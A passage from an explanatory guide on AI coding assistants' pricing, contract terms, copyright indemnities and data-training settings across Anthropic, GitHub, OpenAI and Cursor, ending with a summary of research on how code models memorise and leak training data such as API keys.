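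The plan prices stayed the same, and each plan now includes credits equal to its monthly price, which is $10 for Copilot Pro, $19 per user for Business, and $39 for Pro+ and Enterprise. Code completions (the short suggestions that appear as a developer types) don't use credits. Developers who run out of credits can no longer switch to a cheaper model, so they have to stop or pay for more.

This is a large price increase for long agent sessions. Copilot Pro's 2025 allowance covered 60 sessions of five prompts each on a standard model. If GitHub's rates match the providers' list prices, $10 now covers a little over three sessions like the worked example on a model priced like Sonnet 5.5. People who mostly use completions and ask an occasional question may not notice.

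Individuals on annual Pro and Pro+ plans did not change over in June. They keep premium requests until their plans expire, although GitHub raised the number of requests that each model uses up. Business and Enterprise customers received extra credits over the summer ($30 and $70 per user a month), which ended on 1 September, according to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*. A company that based its budget on its July bill will therefore have underestimated its autumn costs.

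GitHub also changed when companies pay. Smith (2026) reported at the end of August, in *GitHub Tightens Copilot's Billing and Governance Rules Ahead of a Busy Fall*, that customers would have to pay for new Business and Enterprise seats before users get access, starting on 1 September for new customers and 1 October for existing ones. Removing a seat doesn't bring a refund, so a company that hands out seats freely at the start of a billing cycle now can't recover their cost for that cycle.

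### Whether credits change the contract

A personal subscriber who pays API rates is still covered by consumer terms. Anthropic's Consumer Terms cover the products it offers to individuals, including Claude.ai and Claude Pro, however the customer pays, and they provide for fees "based on usage". Under these terms, the Commercial Terms don't extend to Claude.ai or Claude Pro use "for individuals or entities". If a company reimburses its developers for Pro subscriptions, consumer terms therefore apply to their code.

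The terms that cover Anthropic's credits also depend on the customer's account. According to Anthropic's terms for promotional credits, the Consumer Terms cover both the credits and the use of Claude for Pro and Max subscribers, while the Commercial Terms cover both for Team and Enterprise subscribers. Credits that a business buys fall under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), which form part of the customer's existing agreement.

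Since October 2026, Anthropic has included monthly API credits with Max, Ultra and Team plans. To claim them, the subscriber links a Claude Console organisation to the plan, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. The credits pay for use through that organisation, and the Commercial Terms apply to that use. They expire at the end of each billing cycle, and they can't pay for ordinary Claude Code sessions or top up a subscription that has run out of allowance.

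Claude Code has one partial exception, the command `claude -p`, which developers often use in scripts to run a single prompt without an interactive session. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* lists it among the things the monthly credits cover, provided that it runs with an API key from the linked organisation. If the developer is signed in with the plan instead, the command draws on the subscription's allowance. The same script on a Max account can therefore run under either contract.

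| How the developer pays Anthropic | Where the use is billed | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance on Pro, Max or Ultra | Personal Claude account | Consumer Terms |
| Usage credits on Pro, Max or Ultra | Personal Claude account | Consumer Terms |
| Allowance or usage credits on Team | The company's Team account | Commercial Terms |
| Monthly API credits from Max, Ultra or Team | Linked Console organisation | Commercial Terms |
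| API credits bought on the Console | Console organisation | Commercial Terms |

Anthropic nearly separated scripted use from its subscriptions. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that from 15 June every paid plan would get a separate monthly pool of credits for scripted use, ranging from $20 on the cheapest plan to $200 on the largest. Subscribers who used up the pool would be cut off unless they had turned on paid extra use. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. The API credits it added in October did not change how the subscriptions treat scripted use.

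OpenAI's data terms for Codex depend on the sign-in method, so credits bought on a personal ChatGPT account shouldn't change them either. In every case, the account to check is the one the tool is signed in to.

### Costing a team of 40

A company that wants to give Claude Code to 40 developers can buy Team seats, pay by the token with API keys, or sign up for an Enterprise plan.

According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*, a standard Team seat costs $20 a month with annual billing or $25 month by month, and a premium seat costs $100 or $125. Standard seats include 1.25 times Pro's allowance per five-hour session, and premium seats include 6.25 times. The annual-billing prices match the $20 and $100 monthly prices of Pro and Max, so a company with at least two users that commits for a year gets a better contract, under commercial terms, and somewhat more use per session at no extra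 cost. Team plans are limited to 150 seats.

An Enterprise seat, by contrast, includes no usage. The fee covers each person's access to Claude and Claude Code, and the company pays API rates for every token, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic used to charge up to $200 per user per month, with a set amount of discounted tokens included, and replaced that with a $20 seat plus usage. Companies on the older Enterprise seats move to the new model when they renew.

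For metered use, the table takes Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 per developer per month.

| Way of paying | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 premium Team seats, annual billing | $4,000 | $48,000 |
| 40 premium Team seats, monthly billing | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Metered use on API keys | $6,000–10,000 | $72,000–120,000 |
| Enterprise seats at $20 plus the same use | $6,800–10,800 | $81,600–129,600 |

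The premium seats are cheapest if the allowance covers most of the work. With annual billing, the team could spend another $2,000 a month on usage credits ($50 per developer) before reaching the low end of the metered estimate, and $6,000 before reaching the high end. A few heavy users could use up the $2,000. If four of the 40 developers each spent $500 a month on credits, the total bill, including seats, would be $6,000 a month.

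Forty premium seats are probably too many, though. Team plan members can't share their allowances, so a premium seat costs $100 a month even if its owner opens the tool only twice. A company could instead combine 30 standard seats with 10 premium ones for $1,600 a month with annual billing. That is $2,400 less than 40 premium seats, and the company can spend the difference on credits if it needs them. A premium seat costs five times as much as a standard one and includes five times the use, so there is no bulk discount. It pays off for someone who would otherwise spend more than $80 a month on credits, or who regularly needs Fable, which standard seats don't include.

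With metered use, by contrast, the company pays nothing for people who don't use the tool, but there is no limit on what the heaviest users can cost. Someone who uses $600 of tokens a month costs $620 on the current Enterprise plan, compared with at most $200 before. The change makes little difference for the average developer.

Two details could raise the Enterprise figure. The average covers only Claude Code, but an Enterprise plan also charges API rates for ordinary chat and for Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* also lists a minimum of 20 seats for companies that buy online and 50 for those that buy through the sales team. A team of 40 that buys through the sales team to get monthly invoices would pay for ten empty seats, another $200 a month. Companies that buy online can't drop seats until the year is over.

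If the team also runs Claude in its own automated tests or scripts, the Team plan's API credits, worth up to $500 a month, would cover some of the cost. Neither the Enterprise plan nor a plain API account includes them.

Copilot Business would cost the same 40 developers $760 a month and return all of it as credits that the company can pool. If they used as many tokens at the same prices, the total would be $6,000 to $10,000, the same as on API keys. By contrast, Claude Enterprise charges $800 in seat fees on top of use, so the plan's other features have to justify that amount.

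### What the business price buys besides usage

Personal subscribers can set and raise their own monthly spend limit, while business accounts let someone else set it. On a Team plan, an owner decides whether members can buy extra use and sets a limit for the whole organisation. Limits for individual members aren't available to every Team organisation, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*. Enterprise plans have limits for the organisation, for groups and for individuals. Companies on the Console can cap Claude Code spending with a workspace limit, and those that buy through a cloud platform set their limits there.

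The last request can exceed these caps because Anthropic checks the balance before each request and counts the tokens afterwards. If one member of a Team plan runs out, the others aren't affected. On an Enterprise plan bought online, everyone draws on the same prepaid balance, and when it reaches zero, usage stops for the whole company until someone with billing rights buys more. Large Enterprise customers pay afterwards by invoice, so without a cap they may not notice a runaway agent until the bill arrives.

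Copilot's limits apply to users, organisations, cost centres and enterprises, according to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*. A user-level budget covers all the credits a person uses, including those from the shared pool, so it stops one developer from using up everyone else's share early in the month.

Enterprise adds records and controls that Team lacks, including audit logs of user actions and data access, automatic account creation and removal based on the company's directory, an interface for exporting activity and chat histories to compliance systems, and control over how long Anthropic keeps data. For a team of 40 that would otherwise buy premium seats, these features cost roughly $2,800 to $6,800 a month, based on the table above. That is expensive for an audit log unless a regulator or customer contract requires one.

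Team plans have single sign-on, but they offer less information about cost, because Anthropic doesn't convert use within a seat's allowance into dollars and the owner's spending report covers only usage credits.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms include an indemnity against copyright claims, which applies to a freelancer with an API key as well as a company with 1,000 seats. If Claude reproduces a function from a copyrighted library, a developer puts it into a product, and the library's owner sues, Anthropic defends the customer and pays any judgment. The indemnity covers claims about the output and claims about the data used to train the model. Anthropic's liability is usually limited to the fees paid over the past 12 months, but that limit doesn't apply to these claims.

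The exclusions matter a great deal for code, because developers edit most generated code and always combine it with their own. Anthropic doesn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes to the output, from combining the output with other technology, or from the customer's own input. The words "to the extent" limit these exclusions, since a function copied word for word would infringe whether or not it sat inside a larger program. Coverage is harder to judge for a partly rewritten function. A version history that separates the model's commits from later edits would help to show where the copied part came from.

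The indemnity excludes patent claims over an invention contained in the output and trademark claims over the use of an output in trade. The customer has to report a claim promptly and let Anthropic run the defence. The indemnity covers "paid use", so a company that relies on free or bundled credits may want Anthropic to confirm in writing that they count.

Personal subscribers get no such promise. Under the Consumer Terms, they instead agree to cover Anthropic's costs from claims related to their use of the service. Anthropic's total liability to a subscriber is limited to the fees of the past six months or $100, whichever is greater, which comes to $600 for someone on Max.

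Cover differs at other companies. Le Fil IA's *Agents de codage IA en entreprise* (2026), a machine-written summary of a comparison published in September, lists unlimited cover for unmodified code on Copilot Business and Enterprise, but none on Copilot's individual plans. Cursor's main agreement covers its suggestions, while Cognition, which makes the Devin agent, excludes generated code. No human reviewed the summary before it was published, so buyers should check these clauses in each contract.

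## Checking whether the provider may train on your code

Whether a provider may train new models on a coding session depends on the account in use, the terms that cover that account and its training setting. A few exceptions apply even when training is off. It helps to check these in order, because each account has its own terms and setting. For example, a developer with two Claude accounts can turn training off in one but work in the other, where it may still be on.

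### From the sign-in to the setting

A leftover API key overrides a Claude subscription, so developers can easily mistake which account they are using. GitHub users can look up their Copilot plan in their licensing settings.

The terms depend on the type of account, not on how much you pay. Consumer terms let the provider train on your sessions if the setting allows it, while commercial terms rule out training unless the customer opts in. For example, OpenAI trains by default on the sessions of someone who pays $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, but not on those of a freelancer with a few dollars of API credit.

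A third-party editor adds its own data policy to the model company's. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, users who supply their own API key still send every request through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt. Cursor's agreements forbidding model companies to store its users' code or train on it don't cover these requests, so the model company's own terms apply instead.

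On a personal account, the user's setting then decides. The table gives the defaults, with the date of each provider's wording.

| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts and API | Where personal users change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The user chooses; Anthropic trains if the setting is on | No training unless the customer opts in | Settings > Privacy > Help Improve our AI models |
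| OpenAI, August to October 2026 | Training on | No training unless an API customer opts in | Settings > Data Controls > Improve the model for everyone, plus a separate Codex setting |
| GitHub Copilot, since 24 April 2026 | Training on | No training on Business or Enterprise | Copilot settings > Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training |
| Cursor, July to September 2026 | The user chooses at sign-up; Cursor trains if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode on by default for Enterprise teams | Settings > Privacy |
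| Google, undated | May train on personal accounts and free tiers | No training on paid API keys or Code Assist Standard and Enterprise | Check Google's current terms |

On personal ChatGPT plans, OpenAI shares data for training until the user turns sharing off, according to *What if I want to keep my history on*. The same setting covers Codex, including the screenshots it takes when it operates other programs on the desktop. However, Codex has a second setting, for training on full environments, which neither the ChatGPT setting nor OpenAI's privacy portal changes. *How your data is used to improve model performance* doesn't state the default. Since OpenAI also uses "environment" for the set-up in which Codex Cloud runs tasks, developers should check the second setting before they give Codex Cloud a private repository.

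GitHub shows its training setting only on individual plans, so a developer who can't find it is probably signed in with a Business or Enterprise licence and has nothing to turn off. *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*, from the small review site Brethof AI, reports that the training default also applied to the Copilot Max plan by November 2026.

With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store codebase data, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. On accounts created since 15 October 2025, it may also share prompts with the provider of the model the user selects. The choice at sign-up is easy to get wrong. Martisiute (2026), a professional privacy writer, reports in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that she had allowed training by accident.

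In May 2026, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode was on by default for all team members. By August, Cursor described it as on by default for Enterprise teams. Administrators on both Teams and Enterprise plans can enforce Privacy Mode so that members can't turn it off, and a company on the cheaper Teams plan should do that instead of relying on the default.

The evidence for Google is the weakest. It comes from The Prompt Factory's *Do AI Coding Agents train on your data?*, an undated newsletter that also contains the outdated claim that Anthropic never trains on Claude Code sessions. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, September 2026) lists Gemini among the assistants that collect conversations to improve their answers, but it covers chat services in general, not Google's coding tools.

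### Anthropic's pop-up, August 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on Claude Code sessions by default, whatever the account type. That month, it still promised not to train generative models on feedback that developers sent about the tool.

Anthropic then gave personal users a choice, announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The change covered Free, Pro and Max accounts, including their use of Claude Code, but not business plans, the API or customers of cloud platforms. Existing users saw a pop-up asking them to accept the new terms, with the sharing option already switched on. Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October 2025, after which existing users had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

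If the setting is on, Anthropic may use the entire conversation for training, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. In a coding session, that includes the text of any file the model has read. Anthropic also uses data collected through Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. It doesn't use incognito chats or deleted conversations.

Anthropic also excludes from training raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, and from MCP servers, which give it access to outside tools and databases. It may still train on that content if someone copies it directly into the conversation. This distinction is hard to apply to coding agents, which add the results of tool calls to the context without anyone copying them. The exclusion may therefore not cover customer records that an assistant retrieves from a database.

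The new terms apply only to new or resumed sessions. If you resume a session from before the change, its older code probably falls under the new terms too, because Claude Code re-sends the history.

Anthropic keeps shared sessions for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who decline to share. It separates them from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data before using the sessions. Neither step removes the code itself, and a model may later reproduce parts of what it learned.

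Anthropic said the data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected its systems for detecting harmful content to become more accurate and flag fewer harmless conversations. It said the longer storage supports both aims.

Critics objected mostly to the design of the pop-up. Users who accepted the new terms without looking closely also agreed to share their data for training, and people tend to click through pop-ups that interrupt their work. People who had chosen Claude Code because Anthropic didn't train on their data now had to opt out to keep it that way. In Anthropic's favour, it asked every active user, and it didn't apply the new rule to old sessions unless they were reopened.

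### GitHub's new default, April 2026

As of December 2025, GitHub, its affiliates and third parties also did not use prompts, suggestions or code snippets for model training by default, according to Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals*. The account settings already had a line about training, but GitHub had fixed it at "Disabled", according to Classmethod (2026), a Japanese IT company.

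On 25 March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on "interaction data" from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The data include:

- prompts and the code snippets that Copilot sends to the model
- suggestions that the developer accepts or edits
- code around the cursor, comments and documentation
- file names, the structure of the repository and how the developer moves around in it
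- ratings and other use of Copilot's features

GitHub doesn't train its models on data from Copilot Business or Enterprise, or from repositories that enterprises own. Students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free are also exempt, according to heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026). GitHub left training off for users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvements. It may share the data with companies in its corporate group, including Microsoft, which must respect the user's opt-out, but it doesn't give the data to outside model providers.

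GitHub also excludes the contents of issues, discussions and private repositories "at rest", and it acknowledged that it chose those two words deliberately. It doesn't collect training material from stored private repositories, but it may use any code from them that Copilot processes while the developer is working. That might be the lines around the cursor for a short completion, or dozens of whole files for an agent.

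Over the previous year, GitHub had trained on interaction data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub cited this result to justify the change. It is reasonable evidence that such data helps, though GitHub gave no figures, and an accepted suggestion can still contain a bug. GitHub also called the policy established industry practice and cited Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains, which makes code editors. The comparison with Anthropic is only partly fair, because Anthropic made users choose before they could continue, whereas GitHub enrolled everyone who did nothing.

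The main objection was that the programme was opt-out. The investor Brad Feld wrote in *Opt out is not consent* (2026) that he was appalled GitHub hadn't made it opt-in. GitHub's own discussion thread had 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments when HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* described it. *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default* (Sawers, 2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who argued that nobody in their right mind would opt in, so the default had to be a trick. GitHub could agree that hardly anyone would opt in, and argue that an opt-in programme would therefore yield too little data to improve the models. The dispute is over whether that justifies taking data from people who haven't thought about it.

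Users also asked for a discount if their work was going to improve a product that GitHub sells. They pointed out that the setting covers the whole account, so a developer can't share sessions on an open-source project while withholding those on a client's code. For anyone who does both kinds of work on one account, the only safe choice is to turn training off.

### The European argument about consent

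One commenter Sawers quoted asked what legal basis GitHub had in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the recitals exclude silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. Staying silent until 24 April wouldn't be valid consent, nor would accepting a pop-up with the switch already on.

Many European privacy advocates think companies must ask people before training on their data. Max Schrems, founder of the campaign group noyb, argued in 2024 that EU law requires at least that, when noyb filed complaints about X's use of personal data (Fortune, 2024).

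But the GDPR allows grounds other than consent, and GitHub relies on one of them. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it named AI development as a "legitimate interest" for users in the European Economic Area and the UK. On this ground, a company may process personal data without consent unless the person's rights override its interest, and the person can object.

European decisions so far have favoured the companies. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop Meta from training on its users' public data, and accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interest. The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the court's reasoning convincing and noted that it matched the regulators' assessments. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised the data protection authorities' common position as allowing companies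 to rely on legitimate interest if they meet certain conditions. Lawmakers were discussing whether to write this into the GDPR, and some objected that it would let companies process personal data for AI on a large scale without consent.

The Cologne ruling doesn't settle the Copilot case, because it concerned public posts and the court applied the standards for an injunction. Developers have a stronger expectation of privacy when they type a prompt in a private repository. Most source code contains little personal data, so a European company that wants to keep its algorithms out of a model gets more protection from a commercial contract than from winning the argument about consent.

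### What the setting doesn't stop

Feedback is the most common exception. When a user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, even if the user has opted out of training.

Anthropic may also train on chats and coding sessions that a commercial customer's users explicitly report as feedback or bugs. A single developer can therefore release a session that the company's contract would otherwise have protected, without asking an administrator. Claude Code's `/feedback` command can do the same, and it can also open an issue in a public GitHub repository, so it is worth reading the report before posting it.

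Companies need two settings to close this route. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons with "Rate chats", under Organization settings > Data and Privacy. An administrator can turn off `/feedback` in Claude Code by setting `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` to `1` in the shared settings file. As of May 2026, `/feedback` was off by default for customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's platform or Microsoft Foundry.

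Safety review is another exception on personal Claude accounts. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may use it to train its Safeguards team's misuse-detection models, even if the user has turned training off. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, it may also use such conversations for safety research. These uses are narrower than training the next Claude, but developers who work on malware analysis or penetration testing are more likely than most to trigger a classifier, so they can't rely on the setting to prevent all training on their conversations.

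Customers can also join programmes that allow training. In Anthropic's Development Partner Program, an administrator shares the Claude Code sessions of everyone in the organisation. The programme covers only Claude Code input and output on Anthropic's own API, not the Claude apps or other API calls. Anthropic informs members, but they can't choose individually. According to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*, customers with prepaid billing can join on the Console's data retention page, while those who pay by invoice must ask their account executive. Organisations with zero data retention can't join.

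OpenAI lets API customers share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or all their inputs and outputs, for a single project or the whole organisation. ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces and customers with zero data retention can't do this. A contractor using a client's API key may want to ask whether the client has opted into either kind of sharing, because the contractor's own account settings won't show it.

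A new product or a new owner can also make a data policy less certain. In August 2026, Cursor turned on Origin, its code-hosting service, by default for paid plans. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had published no data terms for the service. The same week, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company and said it expected SpaceX's computing power to help it build stronger models.

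In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* described a possible problem that Cursor engineers found while developing Grok Bot, a personal agent for SpaceX's AI unit. Cursor's business customers therefore have a reason to ask which of their data the two companies share, and for what purpose, though an investigation alone doesn't show that SpaceX trained on anyone's code.

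### Opting out later

Turning the setting off affects future sessions at all of these companies. They differ in how they treat the sessions they already have.

Anthropic makes the clearest promise. After a user opts out, it stops using their stored sessions in new training runs, but the sessions remain in runs that have already started and models that have already been trained. If a Max subscriber shares sessions from January and opts out in June, Anthropic may still have used those sessions to train a model released in the autumn if training began in May, but it will leave them out of a run that begins in July. Deleting a conversation also keeps it out of future training, so a user can withdraw one shared by mistake and keep sharing the rest.

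OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after the user opts out. GitHub stops collecting data "from that point forward". Neither company says in these statements that it will stop using what it has already collected, so if a Copilot user opts out in December, their sessions from 24 April until then may still be used for training.

Users can ask for their personal data to be deleted, and GitHub's European users can object to its processing. These rights are a weak remedy for code. Anthropic warns in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that the rights are limited and that acting on requests about its training data is complex. A company that leaves the Development Partner Program stops sharing new sessions, but Anthropic keeps the earlier ones for up to two years.

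It is therefore best to check the setting before the first session on a repository. A developer who later finds it enabled should turn it off and, on Claude, also delete the affected sessions.

### A personal account on a company's repository

Suppose a company pays for Claude Team seats, but a developer opens its private repository at home with a personal Max account that has data sharing turned on. Anthropic may train on that session. The company's contract with Anthropic doesn't cover the session, and the company can't see or change the sharing setting. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an exception for code that belongs to a user's employer.

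In its FAQ on the April change, GitHub promised not to train on the contents of a paid organisation's repositories, even when someone works on them with an individual Copilot plan. It also said it excludes the interaction data of any user who is a member or outside collaborator of a paid organisation. Read literally, this exempts those users everywhere, including in their personal projects. But the scope is unclear, because at least one member of a paid organisation could still turn training on or off in the account settings, which would be pointless if the exemption covered everything.

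The exemption also has gaps however it is read. It depends on a paid organisation, so a start-up that keeps its private code in a free GitHub organisation may not qualify. GitHub acknowledged in the same FAQ that Copilot also works on files with no connection to a GitHub repository, and in that case GitHub may be unable to identify the code's owner. This could happen with a copy that a consultant received as a zip file, or with a project that the client hosts elsewhere.

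Under GitHub's terms, individual users who don't opt out give GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. An employee usually has no authority to grant a licence to the employer's code, so one who does may have breached an employment contract or a client's confidentiality agreement. GitHub can point to the terms the employee accepted.

In response to the April change, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows staff working on code that the university owns or sponsors to use Copilot only through its Business or Enterprise licences. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must turn training off and get written approval in advance.

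## What training on customer code can expose

If a consultant works on a client's private repository from a personal account with the training setting on, the client faces three risks. A later model might reproduce part of the code word for word, or reveal a password or key that the session contained. It might also write a function that does the same job as the client's but with different names and a different structure, so that no text search would link the two. Researchers have observed all three with public code. They know much less about customers' code, because outsiders have no copy of that training data to compare with a model's output.

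### How a session becomes training data

The provider first selects sessions based on the account's setting and any feedback the user sent. This selection goes wrong when the code belongs to someone else, as in the consultant's case.

It then removes identifiers and other sensitive data, but software can only remove what it recognises. Many API keys are easier to detect because they have a fixed prefix and length, but a password can be any string, and a folder path may contain a client's name.

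The next step filters out duplicates, generated files and poor-quality text. Coding sessions are hard to deduplicate because the assistant re-sends earlier messages with every request, and a session may contain a file before and after each edit. A filter that deletes only exact copies keeps all the edited versions.

Finally, the provider trains a model on what remains. Companies usually begin with pre-training on a very large body of text, then continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set. Many then train the model on people's preferences. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which the company trains a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then uses reinforcement learning to steer the main model towards answers that score well. A coding session could supply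 finished code for fine-tuning, accepted and rejected suggestions for the reward model, or just prompts for the reinforcement learning. At any of these stages, the model may learn a particular passage instead of a general pattern.

### When a model has memorised a passage

Most studies use a definition of memorisation by Nicholas Carlini and others, which Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, apply to code. A string *s* is extractable from a model *f*, given *k* tokens of context, if two conditions hold:

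- The training data contain some *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*.
- *f* outputs *s* when it receives *p* as its prompt and always picks the most probable next token.

In a typical test, *p* is the first 100 tokens of a passage and *s* is the next 50.

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, a model that samples at random will produce the passage exactly about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so in about 60% of attempts. Training raises these probabilities each time the passage comes up, so a second or third copy can be enough to make the model usually produce a passage it would otherwise almost never produce.

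Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorisation rises with model size and prompt length, as well as with how often a passage is repeated in the training data. A larger model has more capacity to store individual passages in addition to general patterns. A longer prompt matches fewer other passages that contain the same words. All three relationships were log-linear, so each doubling of a factor adds roughly the same amount of memorisation.

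The definition has a weakness, which is that a good model can complete predictable text it has never seen. After `range(10`, a closing bracket proves nothing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare each passage with similar passages that can't have been in the training data, such as Wikipedia articles written after the model's cutoff date. They score every passage by how readily the model generates it and calculate

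*p̂* = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) ÷ (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of comparison passages. With 999 of them and a false-positive rate of 1%, a passage counts as memorised only if at most nine comparison passages match or beat its score. When Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, about 24% of the apparent extractions of 10-token passages turned out to be false positives.

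Cooper and colleagues' method also detects memorisation that never shows in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold for counting a 50-token passage from a book as memorised was a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. No realistic number of requests would produce a passage that unlikely, so they reserve the word "extractable" for passages that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. Extractability in this sense matters more to a client whose code went into training.

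### Copies, prompts and model size in code

Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2 on 20,000 public Java files that the models hadn't seen in pre-training, going through the data three times. For each level of repetition, they picked 1,000 passages, gave the model 100 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The table compares the smallest and largest models, with 3 billion and 15 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. The "before" figures are the published rates minus the published increases.

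| Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | 3B before | 3B after | 15B before | 15B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Twice | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Three times | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three times | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

For passages that occur once in the training data, fine-tuning raised the completion rate by only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. The models could already complete the rest before fine-tuning. One extra copy of a passage raised the rate about fivefold.

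The largest model gained most in the first three rows, as Carlini and colleagues' result would predict. Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, but that holds only in the last row, where the 3B model gained more than the 15B one. As expected, longer prompts increased leakage. The 15B model reproduced 89% of the most repeated passages with 250 tokens of context, up from 61% with 100.

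How often a model reproduces a passage also depends on its content. Among passages that occurred three times, the 15B model reproduced 69% of licence texts and 55% of dictionaries and similar data, but 39% of ordinary program logic. Reproducing licences is harmless, but reproducing dictionaries is more worrying because developers often keep settings, customer-specific values and sometimes credentials in them.

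### Fine-tuning leaks more than reinforcement learning

How much a session exposes depends heavily on how the provider trains on it. Pappu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested this with synthetic Python programs on Gemini Nano-1, a small model. When they fine-tuned the model directly on one group of programs, it memorised 17.6% of them. When they used the same programs only to train the reward model, Gemini Nano-1 memorised 0.9%. In another group of programs, they planted invented file paths that looked personal, each in about 15 programs. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, while the model exposed to them only through the reward model never did.

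Reinforcement learning by itself led to little memorisation, with fewer than 0.5% of its prompts memorised after 70 passes through the data. But 43% to 47% of the ordinary programs that the model had memorised in fine-tuning were still memorised afterwards. Memorisation was much higher with a popular shortcut that trains on preferences without a reward model, at 18% to 20% of the ordinary programs on two Gemma models.

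In a later study, *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got open models to reproduce examples from the models' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, including one maths question word for word. Comparing texts by meaning instead of character by character revealed at least ten times as much memorised material. The technique doesn't carry over directly to closed models such as Claude or GPT, and maths questions in a standard format are easier to repeat than a company's code. Still, Pappu and colleagues found their low rates using near-exact text matching, so those rates may be underestimates.

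A privacy policy that allows "training" without further detail covers all of these methods. A customer negotiating a data-sharing agreement could ask which ones the provider uses.

### Passwords and keys

Credentials are the best-documented leak. In 2023, CodexLeaks, by Niu and colleagues, audited GitHub Copilot for personal data. In 2024, Huang and colleagues masked credentials in public GitHub files and found that code-completion tools could reproduce some of them.

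Newer models still reproduce real personal data. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on programming tasks involving personal data, aiming for 6,000 test cases from each model. The three GPT models produced an average of 1,489 plausible-looking names, addresses, passwords and similar details each. On average, about 302 of these turned up in a GitHub search, and human reviewers confirmed 106 as real, or 17.6 per 1,000 test cases. The rate for the DeepSeek models was 13.3 per 1,000. Most apparent leaks are therefore invented, or at least impossible to trace.

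In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs* (2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues extracted API keys from GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B. They found every one of these keys on public GitHub pages and, for ethical reasons, didn't test whether any still worked.

Both groups confirmed a secret by finding it in public code. That is a sensible check, but it could not have confirmed a leak from a private repository, so a customer's key would have remained among the unconfirmed strings.

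Customers do send keys. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of users' coding conversations with AI models, manually inspected 209 conversations flagged by automatic filters and found real API secrets in 111. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of those 111. These 84 conversations contained only 34 distinct keys, about two and a half conversations per key on average, because some users pasted the same key and prompt repeatedly. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, a second copy sharply increased exact reproduction. Keys are harder to predict than Java, so the experiment's percentages won't transfer, but this kind of repetition helps a model memorise.

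### Does any of this apply to private code?

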